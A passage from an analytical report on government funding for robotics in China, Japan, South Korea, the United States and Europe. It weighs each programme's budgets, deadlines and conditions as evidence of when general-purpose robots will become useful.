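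The largest announced sum is the 1 trillion yuan for the national guidance fund and three regional funds. Several other state investors also put money into robotics:

| Fund or investor | Money announced or managed | What else it covers | What has reached robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| National guidance fund and three regional funds | 1 trillion yuan over 20 years | Other emerging technologies | No separate figure |
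| National AI Industry Investment Fund | $8.2 billion | Other uses of AI | No separate figure |
| Shougang Fund, Beijing | About 100 billion yuan | Nearly 1,000 projects over more than a decade | Part of an early round for Galbot, amount unknown |
| State investors in Fourier Intelligence, Shanghai | | | Nearly $120 million |

The figures come from MERICS, Cheung and Sun and Nye. Only the last row gives an amount that went to a robot maker, and that amount is less than 1% of the size of the Shougang Fund.

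Spread evenly over 20 years, the funds' 1 trillion yuan comes to 50 billion a year for all the technologies they cover. If robotics received a tenth of that, to take an illustrative share, it would get 5 billion yuan (about $750 million) a year. Even the full 50 billion would be less than the 93.5 billion yuan that investors of all kinds put into Chinese robotics in the first half of 2026, by ITJuzi's count.

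A 20-year fund makes sense whether useful robots are near or far off, so it also gives almost no evidence about timing. An observer who started at 20% in the earlier worked example should stay there.

### Subsidies, and what reaches one company

According to Sun and Nye, most of the industry's public capital comes from local governments, which compete for companies. Cheung calls this competition a "subsidy race". Jiangsu offers up to 30 million yuan to a robotics innovation centre, Guangdong up to 100 million yuan to an approved special project, and Suzhou up to 200 million yuan to a research institution. Each figure is the most that one recipient can get, so adding them up would not show how much these governments have paid.

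Shanghai's Minhang district will pay up to 30% of the cost of developing core robot parts, to a maximum of 30 million yuan, under rules it issued in February 2026. To receive the maximum, a company must spend 100 million yuan on the project and have the product on sale. Because the company risks its own money first, such a payment is better evidence than a grant for a promising proposal. But it is evidence about a motor or sensor that somebody wants to buy, not about robots' general ability.

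Purchase subsidies are mostly too small to make humanoids worth buying for ordinary work. Zhejiang pays 15% of the price of a smart home robot, up to 2,000 yuan. That is a significant discount on a robot vacuum but less than 1% of the price of an average Chinese humanoid, which MERICS puts at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. The broker Guotai Securities estimates that a humanoid must cost no more than 160,000 yuan to be commercially viable. At that price, a robot that replaces a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year would pay for itself in two years. If the robot is only half as efficient as the worker, as UBTech's founder says, the limit falls to 80,000 yuan. Even a 30% discount on a 300,000-yuan humanoid would only lower the price to 210,000 yuan, well above either limit, so a company that buys one at that price probably has a reason other than saving on wages.

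The prospectus of Unitree, a successful robotics company, lists 32 million yuan in government grants between 2022 and September 2025, or about 8.5 million a year. It also lists 76 million yuan in tax relief for the first nine months of 2025, about 6.5% of the company's revenue in that period. Unitree's share listing in August 2026 raised about 6.1 billion yuan, some 190 times the total grants.

The tax relief consists of a lower company tax rate, extra deductions for research, and refunds of value-added tax. Much of it grows as a company sells and earns more, so it rewards past success and doesn't show that officials predicted it. Unitree also has the ministry's "little giant" status, a label for smaller companies with strategically useful technology, which gives it priority for public contracts and cheap loans.

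Sun and Nye call these sums the visible edge of a much larger campaign. Grants and tax relief do leave out purchases by public universities, cheap land and state investment in suppliers. But Sun and Nye don't estimate what this other support was worth to Unitree, which also earned more than two-fifths of its core revenue abroad in 2025. Unitree may not be typical, since Fourier received nearly $120 million from state investors, more than seven times Unitree's disclosed grants and tax relief combined.

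### Centres that record training data

China's most distinctive spending is on training grounds, large halls fitted out as factories, shops or homes where people record data for robots. Operators may teleoperate a robot or do a task by hand while wearing cameras and sensor gloves. By the end of June 2026, more than 70 grounds were open and another 46 were planned or under construction, according to an August 2026 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Governments provide land, money or political backing for some of the grounds, and companies such as AgiBot and the retailer JD.com built others for their own use.

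A large ground costs from tens of millions to more than 100 million yuan. At 50 million yuan each, the figure the Academy uses in its example, the 70 open grounds would have cost about 3.5 billion yuan (some $520 million). This is small compared with the announced funds, but the grounds already exist, so the spending on them is a more reliable sign of what officials and companies think robots lack. The Academy calls the shortage of high-quality real-world data the first constraint on embodied AI. Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised a national system for collecting data from real robots to relieve "data hunger".

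So planners see data as a main bottleneck, which also means they don't think robots are ready. But the number of training grounds overstates how sure they are of this. The Academy says that local governments also use the grounds to attract robot makers and their suppliers, and that grounds are spreading to small cities where rent and labour are cheap. A mayor who wants new jobs would build one even if data weren't the bottleneck. The industry ministry lists algorithms, robot bodies and adaptation to each workplace as weaknesses alongside data, so more data alone may not be enough.

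The grounds already open should record on the order of ten million hours of data in 2026, but much of it won't be usable. At many grounds, staff record the same few tasks that are easy to perform and look good to visitors, such as folding clothes and tidying tables. Few record harder tasks, such as pulling a tangle of wet laundry out of a machine and hanging it up. Companies also label their recordings differently, and a model trained on one robot's data often performs much worse on another robot. This criticism is fairly credible because AgiBot and Galbot, which contributed to the Academy's report, have little reason to exaggerate problems with facilities like their own.

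Few data-collection grounds pay for themselves yet, and most have been open for less than a year. The Academy expects a ground that takes an investment of 50 million yuan and produces 100,000 hours of data a year to need more than three years to recover its costs, even if it sells every hour.

Training grounds also add to the sales figures, because each humanoid in one counts as a sale even though it is used to help make later robots useful. Robots are the grounds' largest single expense, and most of the grounds that publish details have around 100 robots. If that held for all 70 grounds, they would contain about 7,000 robots, equal to more than half the humanoids China made in 2025. Some of the robots are arms or other machines, and some arrived in 2026, so the grounds' actual share of 2025 humanoid production is lower.

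### Robots for state-owned firms

In June 2026 China's industry ministry and the agency that supervises state-owned companies started a campaign to put robots to work by the end of the year. The official goal, as Xinhua reports it, is more than 100 valuable uses and the capacity to deploy robots on a scale of ten thousand. English-language reports give the goal as 10,000 robots in more than 100 uses, but the official wording is looser, because China could claim that capacity without having 10,000 robots at work.

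Ten provinces and cities must each find at least 20 uses for humanoid robots, and each participating central state-owned company must find at least ten, according to Trivium China's *Beijing turns SOEs into humanoid robot test beds* (2026). The provinces and cities alone would supply at least 200 uses, twice the national target, before anyone knew whether the robots could do the work well. PolicyCN's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* describes the quotas as a sign that this is more than another demonstration programme. The quotas do make large numbers of robots more likely, but those numbers will reflect an instruction from Beijing as well as customers' choices.

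The campaign has no published budget. The ministry's explanation leaves funding to provinces and state-owned companies, through special funds and rewards. The ministry describes the robots as moving from "kung fu mode" to "work mode" and says that real workplaces will produce the data and experience they lack. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, also presents the deployments as a way to gather training data. On this account, China is deploying the robots to improve them, because they aren't good enough yet. That can be a sensible policy, since Trivium China points out that robots need experience in the field to improve and few customers want to go first. But it means that a robot's presence in a state-owned factory doesn't prove that it is useful there.

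One document from the campaign does set a standard of ability. The form on which provinces and companies report their plans includes a worked example from a battery factory, where workers plug in test connectors that carry several hundred volts. A humanoid doing this job should:

- recognise the connectors correctly at least 98% of the time
- position a plug to within half a millimetre and half a degree
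- finish each connection within 15 seconds
- succeed at least 99% of the time.

This is a demanding test. A robot making a connection every 15 seconds would make 240 an hour, and with a 99% success rate it would fail on two or three of them. The test also requires the precision that Unitree's founder described in November as unresolved. The example calls for ten robots by November 2026. Published company results against standards like these would be much better evidence than a count of robots. Companies also indicate on the form whether they will copy the use elsewhere in their own operations, across their industry or in other industries. Such copying would be informative if companies paid for it themselves.

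State Grid's order, worth 6.8 billion yuan (about $1 billion), is larger than anything the campaign has published. It equals half of Morgan Stanley's forecast for China's whole humanoid market in 2026, although it includes other kinds of robot. An order is a firmer commitment than a fund's target size, but it doesn't show that State Grid has received the robots or paid for them. State Grid may need the robots, because work on power lines is dangerous and inspections are repetitive. It may also be buying them to support the campaign, because it answers to the agency running it. A second order after the campaign ends would suggest that State Grid needs the robots.

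MERICS gives the best argument for taking this kind of support seriously. State help kept many Chinese electric car companies going while they learned to build cheap vehicles, and some of them gradually became technologically competent and now compete worldwide. Early electric cars were expensive and had a short range, but they could already do a car's basic job, and subsidies paid for cheaper batteries and larger factories. A general-purpose robot can't yet do its basic job reliably, and larger factories alone won't change that. The comparison is therefore better evidence that robots will get cheaper than that they will become more capable.

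### Warnings from the planning agency

The planning commission has warned about the boom twice. In November 2025 a representative said that China had around 150 humanoid robot companies and that overcrowding could lead to excess capacity and leave less money for research. At a press conference in August 2026, its spokesperson Li Chao told regions and companies to avoid "blind imitation" and build on their own strengths. She also praised the rapid progress of robots at Beijing's humanoid games and announced the new data collection system.

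Li's two messages are compatible, since the commission wants robots to succeed but doesn't want every city to pay for the same ones. The warnings give reason to treat local plans and company launches as partly copied. They don't show that officials have become pessimistic about the technology, because too many companies can enter a market that is about to take off as easily as one that is decades away.

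There is little sign that the first warning slowed investors or officials. Sun and Nye count 210 investment deals in embodied AI in the first quarter of 2026, worth more than 30 billion yuan. In August, the humanoid games in Beijing ended two days before Li's second warning. The city's E-Town development zone had recently announced a goal of 100,000 embodied AI robots, while the 2025 plan for all of Beijing had been to have about 10,000 in use.

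### General intelligence, defence and dependence on Nvidia

Hannas and colleagues argue that China is paying for more than factory robots. In their view, many Chinese scientists doubt that language models alone can reach artificial general intelligence, because those models learn from descriptions of the world. A robot learns from what happens when it acts, and can keep collecting new data and share what it learns with other robots. The Turing Award winner Yao Qizhi has called embodied general intelligence the next step after language models. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences calls embodiment "the only way" for AI to develop sustainably.

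Official documents support part of this argument. A national guide from October 2024 grades embodied systems in stages, and the final stage is general intelligence. In Shanghai, a 2025 list of tasks for general AI began with computing infrastructure for training robots. But Beijing's 2023 measures listed embodiment as one of several paths to explore, alongside general agents and brain-like intelligence. The ministry's explanation of the 2026 campaign is about factories, hospitals and rescue work and doesn't mention general intelligence. The scientists also have an interest in presenting their own field as the essential one. General intelligence is therefore a plausible motive for research centres and grants, but it doesn't explain why State Grid would order robots.

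Defence may be another motive. Sun and Nye note that the official who runs Beijing's industrial support for robotics also heads the city's defence technology office, and that Unitree's founder sits on a standards committee with representatives of a defence conglomerate. They also cite a 209,000-yuan order for humanoid parts by Beihang University, which does military research. The overlap between the offices is well documented, but the order is weak evidence because it cost less than one average humanoid, and an engineering department could use the motors and radar for ordinary research.

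Some of China's money also goes into making parts that other countries already make. MERICS finds that most major Chinese robot developers depend in some way on Nvidia, the American chip company. Unitree, UBTech, AgiBot and Galbot were among the first to receive its newest computer for robots. Unitree also uses Nvidia's simulation software to train robots, and Galbot uses it to generate data. A Chinese-made replacement would protect these companies if the United States restricted exports of the computers, though it hasn't made that a priority so far. But switching wouldn't in itself make the robots more capable, so China could spend a lot to meet a target for domestic parts, and have good reason to, without bringing general-purpose robots any closer.

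## What do Japan, South Korea, the United States and Europe fund, and with what deadlines?

Chinese announcements rarely make clear who will receive the money or what the recipients must achieve. Japan's largest programme is easier to check, because the government has named the recipients, published deadlines and made later payments depend on reviews. The robotics research programmes of South Korea, the European Union and the main American science agency are much smaller. The United States also restricts robot imports, which is evidence of its security concerns rather than of how soon it expects robots to become useful.

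### Japan's payment to Noetra

On 30 June 2026 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) chose Noetra, a new company, and AIST, a state research institute, to lead the development of a multimodal foundation model, which handles images, video and sound as well as text. In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026), the minister, Ryosei Akazawa, described it as a key project of the country's robotics strategy. Noetra will build the model, and AIST will do supporting research with institutes in Japan and abroad. Noetra's core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, and the company says 44 companies and organisations have invested. The robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries are also taking part.

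AFP's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots by 2040* (2026) cites media reports that the Japanese government would provide up to 1 trillion yen ($6.1 billion) over five years, depending on results. Asia Times puts the funding for the first fiscal year, which ends in March 2027, at 387.3 billion yen ($2.4 billion). That is almost two-fifths of the maximum, and METI budgeted it before Noetra had a model that anyone could review. The rest would average about 153 billion yen a year over the other four years.

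The state agency NEDO manages the project and pays its full cost. NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, the project's official plan, explains that a competitive model needs so many processors that a private Japanese company could hardly afford them alone. Noetra plans to build a computing centre with about 27,500 of Nvidia's latest chips. Construction is due to start in April 2027 and operations in June 2028, only nine months before the project's first major deadline. Until then, Noetra will rent computing power from Japanese providers.

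NEDO's goals and Noetra's own timetable match closely:

| Deadline | NEDO's goal | Noetra's plan |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Performance level left to a committee | Begin building a model that reasons, follows instructions and has advanced Japanese |
| March 2029 | A model that understands text, images, video and sound, and generates artificial training data for companies' own models | A model that handles text, images, video and sound together |
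| March 2031 | A model that also reasons about physical properties and real spaces | "Real-world Native AI" that understands space and physical properties |

Neither of NEDO's two dated goals requires a robot to do anything. A model could meet both by watching a video of a kitchen and correctly predicting that a glass will fall and break, without controlling a robot hand. Other companies are supposed to build robot models on top of the project's model. The project is therefore a bet that robots need a better understanding of the world, and success in 2031 would not show how well they can act on that understanding.

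Two smaller Japanese projects focus more directly on robots. The AI Robot Association (AIRoA), an industry body, is developing a robot foundation model with state support and plans to release a test version as open source around June 2027, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*. Separately, NEDO is inviting proposals for robots that use touch, with funding of up to 10 billion yen over at most five years, which is at most a hundredth of the money for Noetra. The winning team must build one model that combines sight, touch, force and language and adjusts a movement while the robot is in contact with an object. It must then show that the robot copes when materials, individual items or their positions vary from day to day. These requirements test embodied AI much more directly than NEDO's goals for Noetra do.

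### What the reviews will test

Noetra's funding is milestone funding. METI set out the procedure in its April 2026 evaluation plan, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）*. Officials check progress every quarter and can change the project's direction. In a separate "stage-gate" review, outside experts judge the results and decide whether further investment makes sense. METI needs their approval both to request the next year's budget and to pay it out. METI promises to publish the outcomes, subject to confidentiality.

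NEDO says the experts will assess the model Noetra releases, compare it with developments elsewhere and decide each year whether the project continues. The government can therefore stop paying more easily than if it had promised the whole trillion yen at the start.

The reviews will be good evidence only if they are hard to pass, and it isn't yet clear that they will be. NEDO resets the performance measures every year because nobody has established a standard test for models of this kind. Resetting them is reasonable, since a target set in 2026 could be trivial by 2029. But a committee that wants the project to continue could also choose a target it knows Noetra can reach.

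The other targets are easier to measure but provide less evidence about robots. AIST and its partners are meant to have 30 papers accepted at major conferences in the first year and 60 in fiscal 2028, which measures research activity. By fiscal 2030, at least 80% of Japanese companies working on physical AI are meant to be using Noetra's model. However, METI counts only companies that already receive a certain amount of state support, and they may use the model partly to stay on good terms with the government.

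In the earlier worked example, a pass in a demanding review raised the observer's probability that useful robots are near from 20% to 50%. If the review were lenient, a failure would be far more informative than a pass. Suppose Noetra would pass with probability 0.95 if useful robots are near and 0.85 if they are far. A pass would then raise the observer's probability from 20% to only 22%, while a failure would lower it to about 8%.

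Noetra starts behind its foreign rivals. METI first wants a model with about the same basic performance as the open models that Japanese companies commonly use, and Asia Times reports that Noetra doesn't aim to compete with OpenAI and other developers of advanced general models. If Noetra failed a review, the most likely reason might be that a new company had struggled to catch up. In that case, the failure would be weak evidence about robotics elsewhere.

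Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* reports that by 20 August, less than two months after choosing Noetra, METI was already preparing a budget request of 7.7 trillion yen for fiscal 2027. A first review held before that request could probably have judged only plans and early work.

Outsiders may learn more from Noetra's models than from the reviews. Noetra has to provide its trained models to Japanese developers while the project is still running, according to NEDO's project summary, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*. METI wants at least one release a year. Robot makers can then test whether the model improves their machines. If it doesn't, they have no reason to keep using it, except for any pressure that comes with state support.

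### Why Japan wants its own model

Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, argues that Japan can't safely depend on foreign AI, because a factory whose production line was controlled by a foreign model might have to stop if a change in another country's laws cut off access. He has called the company a "last chance" for Japan, according to The Next Web's *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*. But Noetra's computing centre will run on American chips, so the project would reduce Japan's dependence without ending it.

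Akazawa thinks Japan can lead in physical AI because of the records it accumulates in elderly care, disaster response, factories and the dismantling of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. At the project's launch in July, according to GENIAC (2026), METI's programme for AI developers, he said that being an ageing and disaster-prone country could become an advantage because "that is where the data lies". This is plausible for factories, where Japanese companies have decades of detailed records. It is less certain for robots in homes, because care homes' records don't usually include the hand movements a robot would have to learn.

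The project also has a climate goal, as the government is paying for it with bonds meant for the transition to clean energy. METI wants AI to help cut Japan's carbon dioxide emissions by about 60 million tonnes in 2035. It multiplies the country's recent emissions by the share that it expects AI to save in each sector:

| Sector | Emissions in fiscal 2023 | Expected saving | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
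| Industry | 340 million tonnes | 9.6% | 33 million tonnes |
| Transport | 190 million tonnes | 4.0% | 8 million tonnes |
| Buildings | 310 million tonnes | 6.8% | 21 million tonnes |

The percentages draw on International Energy Agency estimates for the use of AI in general and don't depend on Noetra, so the target isn't a forecast of what its model will achieve.

All these motives would justify the project even if METI thought general-purpose robots were 15 years away. A country that worries about losing access to foreign AI has to start building its own long before it needs it.

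### Ten million robots by 2040

Japan's plans for using robots reveal more about expected progress than its budget does. The government's robotics strategy, *AIロボティクス戦略* (2026), aims to introduce about 10 million AI robots by 2040 in 18 fields, from shipbuilding and farming to policing and elderly care. An accompanying set of roadmaps, *各分野別のＡＩロボティクス実装ロードマップ* (2026), describes which tasks should come first and, for some fields, how many robots should be at work:

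| Field | Target for 2030 | Target for 2040 | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories that make many products in small batches | 160,000 | 2.21 million | 30% |
| Warehouses and delivery | 80,000 | 1.6 million | 35% |
| Both | 240,000 | 3.81 million | 32% |

In these two fields, 94% of the robots are due after 2030. Growth of about a third a year is fast for industrial machinery but would be slow for a technology that had just had a sudden breakthrough. If the number of robots grew by 70% a year, the rate Morgan Stanley expects for Chinese humanoid sales, the two fields would reach their 2040 targets in about 2035.

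The order of tasks also suggests gradual progress. Until 2030 the government will concentrate on robots that patrol or move things, in jobs such as inspection, cleaning and loading. It says a robot can be useful for moving things even if it is slow and not very precise. "Finger work", such as pinching, kneading and fitting parts together, is to follow from about 2030, when the government expects to need general-purpose robots that can cope with objects of varying shape and position.

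According to the roadmaps, AI-controlled robots can so far do only simple work, and they still have problems with speed and accuracy. They use their fingers mostly in tasks where they can try again after a mistake. Legged robots have trouble planning a route and walking steadily even in simple surroundings. These are candid assessments from a government that wants companies to buy robots, and they fit with AFP's observation that AI robots still have limited use in real life despite heavy investment.

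The worked example counts a breakthrough as "near" if it comes within five years, by late 2031. The roadmaps place the start of dexterous work at the very end of that period and most adoption well after it. This is some, but not strong, evidence against a near breakthrough, because officials have no special knowledge of when research will succeed and may prefer dates they are unlikely to miss.

Adoption could also be slow for reasons that have little to do with AI. Japanese safety rules require fences or similar protection around most industrial robots with a rated output above 80 watts. Fire rules may restrict robots that charge themselves unattended, and fire walls can block their routes through a large warehouse. Small factories often have to rearrange a whole production line before a robot can be useful, which can cost too much for the volume they produce. Even a perfect robot model would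 not immediately solve these problems, so the 2040 date is a better guide to when the government expects robots to be common than to when it expects them to become capable.

The targets assume that the government will have all the policy resources it needs. It plans to support companies that adopt robots and to buy robots regularly for disaster response, construction, defence and research. Japan also wants to encourage adoption while the technology is being developed, rather than afterwards as is usual, so that working robots supply data for better models. As in China's campaign in state-owned companies, some robots will be deployed in order to improve them.

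A labour shortage makes this approach more attractive. In 2025, 52 Japanese logistics companies went bankrupt because they couldn't find enough workers, the second-highest number for any industry. A warehouse that can't hire anyone may accept a robot that works at half a person's speed, so robots could spread in Japan before they are good enough for places where workers are easier to hire.

The strategy's financial goal is for Japanese companies to win more than 30% of the world market in 2040, a share worth about 20 trillion yen. According to METI's evaluation plan, this figure is based on a McKinsey forecast of about 60 trillion yen for the whole market, so the target is not independent evidence that the market will be that large.

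Estimates of Japan's total investment vary with what they include. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi expects 80 trillion yen of public and private investment in physical AI by fiscal 2040, including semiconductors. Asia Times gives 10.5 trillion yen ($64.5 billion) for physical AI. Both sums include money that private companies haven't yet decided to spend, so neither is a government budget.

### The Moonshot programme for 2050

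Japan's Moonshot research programme, which began in 2020 and runs until 2050, has the country's longest deadline. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, says one of the programme's aims is to develop AI robots that learn by themselves, adapt to their surroundings and act alongside people. The federation gives the budget as both $440 million and 25 billion yen, but 25 billion yen is less than half of $440 million at recent exchange rates, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or cover something different.

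One Moonshot goal concerns robots that people control from a distance. More than 180 people with disabilities have used such robots to serve over 160,000 customers at travelling cafés, according to Japan's Cabinet Secretariat. Researchers have also built a system that can run about 1,000 teleoperated robots. These robots already do useful work, but people supply the intelligence, so the results provide almost no evidence about autonomous robots.

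Another goal covers autonomous AI robots, and its new call for research on general-purpose humanoids has much nearer deadlines than 2050:

| Type of project | Number expected | Maximum for each | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole humanoid systems | 2–3 | 3 billion yen | November 2030 |
| Specialised research | 2–4 | 1 billion yen | November 2030 |
| Individual components | 4–8 | 100 million yen | November 2028 |

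The programme will spend 13.8 billion yen (about $84 million) if it funds the largest number of projects at the maximum rate. Apptronik raised about six times as much in a single round in February 2026. Small grants for several competing teams make sense if officials don't know which design will work. Such grants also suggest that Japan still treats the autonomous humanoid as a research problem.

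### South Korea's plan to 2028

South Korea's fourth basic plan on intelligent robots, announced in January 2024, provides 180 billion won ($128 million) through 2028, or about $26 million a year. The International Federation of Robotics says the plan is meant to improve technology, train workers and make Korean robot companies more competitive. Japan will spend more than 90 times South Korea's annual amount on the first year of Noetra's project, though largely on a model that is not specific to robots.

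The difference doesn't show that South Korea expects less from AI. In the week that Japan chose Noetra, South Korea announced public and private investment of hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres and chipmaking, according to AFP. Some of those chips and data centres could eventually serve robots, but none would be included in a count of robotics research.

South Korea is also a useful case for judging how quickly robots spread. It has 1,012 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, more than any other country, and the figure has risen by about 5% a year since 2018, a rate at which it would double in 14 years. These are mostly conventional machines that already do their jobs well, yet they have spread gradually even with wealthy manufacturers and strong government support. Robots that could do many more jobs might spread faster, but they would face some of the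 same installation and reorganisation costs.

### American research money

The United States funds robotics through several agencies whose budgets measure very different things:

| Agency | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | About $70 million, requested for 2024 | Research on robots for workplaces, hospitals and homes |
| Department of Defense | $10.3 billion in its 2023 budget | Autonomy and robotics for the military |
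| NASA | $53 billion for fiscal 2021–2025 | The whole Artemis programme to return astronauts to the Moon |

These figures come from the International Federation of Robotics, and only the first is close to spending on general-purpose robots. The defence budget is almost 150 times as large, but it covers many kinds of autonomous military systems. A drone can follow a route over open ground without the skills a robot needs to fold laundry. Artemis is mainly a programme for sending people to the Moon, so its budget shouldn't be included in a total for robotics.

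The science foundation's programmes have also changed. The International Federation of Robotics listed the National Robotics Initiative 3.0 among the main American programmes in the January 2023 edition of its survey. Its overview of the 2025 edition instead names the foundation's basic research on intelligent robots and autonomous systems. As with China's research grants, funding for basic research suggests that some problems remain unsolved.

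Newer American efforts are spread across other agencies. Nearly 15 robotics projects support the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's main science and technology initiative, and the Coast Guard set up a robotics office in August 2025. FedScoop's *House lawmakers lay groundwork to create robotics commission* also describes a bipartisan bill to create an 18-member national commission on robotics. The commission would advise the government on how to keep a technological lead and attract investment, and would close 18 months after its final report. It would have no research programme of its own and no deadline for robots to reach particular capabilities. Its report would be its main value as evidence, if the members asked engineers hard questions and published the answers.

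### American import controls

Restrictions on foreign robots can raise American companies' sales without funding any research. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates devices that use radio, added foreign-made mobile robots, such as humanoids and four-legged robots, to its list of security risks. *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mintz, explains that new models on that list can't get the approval they need for sale in the United States.

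The rule depends on where a robot is made, so it also applies to American companies that manufacture abroad. Models the commission had already approved can stay on sale, and some software updates can continue until at least January 2029. Companies can ask the Department of War for exemptions, which it has been granting in batches since September. It considers security risks and whether the applicant will build up manufacturing in the United States.

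On 28 October, President Trump signed a second measure, a proclamation declaring that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. It covers far more products than the July restriction, including parts and ordinary factory machines, but it hasn't changed any tariffs yet. American officials must first negotiate with other countries and report by about 26 April 2027. Trump could then impose tariffs or quotas, or set up a programme to encourage investment in American factories.

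The government could adopt both measures without believing that useful robots are close. One of its concerns is that foreign machines process and store sensitive data, and a clumsy humanoid with cameras can record the inside of a factory as well as a skilled one can. It could also want to bring manufacturing home even if it expected slow progress, because the proclamation covers machines that have been useful for decades.

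The controls could speed up or slow down progress, and it is hard to say which. American robot makers will face less competition at home and may find it easier to raise money. But researchers are the main buyers of Unitree's humanoids, and American laboratories may now have to pay more for new robots or keep using older ones. Tariffs on motors and other parts would also raise American robot makers' costs. A rise in their sales after these measures would be poor evidence that their robots had improved, since some customers would have switched suppliers because of the measures.

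### Europe's research programmes

Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, has 95.5 billion euros to spend by 2027, but that total is a poor guide to its robotics funding. Its robotics-related work received 174 million euros for 2023 to 2025, or about 58 million a year. The three-year amount is about 0.2% of the whole budget, and it supports several aims, including industrial leadership in AI and data, clean energy and health.

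Germany's High-Tech Strategy has a total budget of 350 million euros and runs until 2026, according to the International Federation of Robotics. An action plan for robotics research is meant to connect research centres through a new Robotics Institute Germany, support skilled workers and turn research results into applications. Germany has 429 industrial robots per 10,000 employees, nearly twice the European Union average of 219, so it has a large industry to protect whether or not general-purpose robots arrive soon.

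These public sums are small compared with private investment. The Korean plan, the German strategy, the European robotics programme and the US National Science Foundation's request add up to about $750 million over several years. Skild AI raised almost twice that in January 2026. Public research grants still matter because they can fund work that no investor expects to profit from, but they can't explain much of the current boom.

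### Comparing the programmes

The federation's survey, *World Robotics R&D Programs 2025*, covers 13 countries and developments up to 2024, so it omits the Noetra project. It concentrates on official research programmes. For China, it highlights one worth $45.2 million, about a third of the Korean plan, and leaves out the guidance funds, subsidies and state orders that make up most of China's support. Ranking countries by these sums would therefore be wrong, but the survey is still useful for comparing aims and deadlines.

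| Programme | Sum | Horizon | Stated motive | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: Noetra's model | Up to 1 trillion yen ($6.1 billion) | March 2031 | Independence from foreign AI, stronger industry, lower energy use | Regular reviews decide further funding |
| Japan: 10 million robots | No single public budget | 2040 | Labour shortages, competitiveness, economic security | Targets assume full policy support |
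| Japan: Moonshot | $440 million or 25 billion yen, figures that conflict | 2050 | Ageing, climate and well-being | New humanoid projects end in 2028 or 2030 |
| South Korea: basic plan on robots | 180 billion won ($128 million) | 2028 | A core industry for the future | None listed |
| United States: science foundation | About $70 million requested | 2024 | Robots for work, health care and homes | One-year budget |
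| United States: defence | $10.3 billion | 2023 | Military use | One-year budget |
| European Union: robotics work programme | 174 million euros | 2023–2025 | Industrial leadership, clean energy, health | None listed |
| Germany: High-Tech Strategy | 350 million euros | 2026 | Skilled labour, practical use of research | None listed |

The shorter deadlines mostly follow budget periods. South Korea's plan ends in 2028 because it is a five-year plan, and nothing in the federation's description suggests that officials expect a particular robot by then. Japan chose its 2040 and 2050 targets more deliberately, and they are consistent with robots spreading gradually over decades. Governments that expected a sudden breakthrough within two or three years would have reason to prepare now, for example with retraining schemes or safety rules for millions of machines. Japan is working on some of those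 rules, but its targets allow more than a decade for most of the robots to arrive.

Even so, the distant deadlines are only modest evidence of slow progress, because a government planning for a shrinking workforce might choose 2040 whatever its engineers said. The budgets are even weaker evidence, because concerns about labour and security would justify them whether general-purpose robots arrive in 2029 or 2045.

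## How well did earlier waves of robotics funding predict progress?

Japan's 10 million robots aren't due until 2040, but the deadlines of several older programmes have passed, so we can compare what their backers promised with what happened. Backers can be right or wrong about three separate things: whether the technology arrives, whether it arrives on time, and whether the companies they fund make a profit.

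A fair comparison has to include successes as well as famous failures. The public cases are the best-known Japanese, European and American robotics programmes that began between 1998 and 2015. Among the private cases, Rethink Robotics and SoftBank's Pepper raised high hopes and failed, while Kiva's warehouse robots succeeded. Self-driving cars are the closest precedent, because investors spent heavily on a physical skill that machines had to learn. Because these cases are all well known rather than randomly chosen, they can show how funding misleads people but not how often.

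### Japan's humanoids

Japan's industry ministry ran its Humanoid Robotics Project from 1998 to 2002. In 1999, members of the consortium said that by the end of the project their humanoid could help with earthquake rescue and chemical spills and work as a watchman, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Robot butler, a Jeeves for the cyber-age*. They started from Honda's P3, which could already walk and climb stairs. They planned to control the robot remotely, because one intelligent enough to act alone would have needed an immense computer.

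By January 2003 the project's humanoid could operate an industrial vehicle under remote control, but AIST (2003) still listed wireless control and climbing aboard unaided as future work. In 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The first robots to enter the reactor buildings were American machines on tracks.

*Research and Development Trends in Robot Technology* (Komatsu, 2004), a study from a Japanese government institute, puts the project's budget at 5 billion yen, a little over $40 million at the time. The Monitor gives $85 million, which may be what the government originally planned to spend. Komatsu criticised Japanese robot projects in general for vague goals and for rarely testing complete systems in the field. The project did produce a good research machine, the HRP-2 humanoid. According to Kawada Robotics' *All-In-One Dual Arm Robot*, HRP-2 became a platform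 for university work, and Japan's National Museum of Nature and Science registered it as technology heritage in 2017.

The market forecasts of the time did much worse. The Japan Robot Association expected household robots to bring in 1.5 trillion yen a year by 2010, 300 times the 5 billion yen that Komatsu reported for 2003. In 2014 the government set a target of multiplying the market for all service robots by 20, to 1.2 trillion yen, which implies a market of about 60 billion yen at the time. That is 4% of what the association had forecast for household robots alone in 2010.

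Komatsu's own forecast was better. Komatsu recommended starting with the best robot shape for a single task and predicted that robot vacuum cleaners would spread quickly. They did, and iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba, sold tens of millions. But iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, after cheaper Chinese competitors took much of its market.

### A "robot revolution" by 2020

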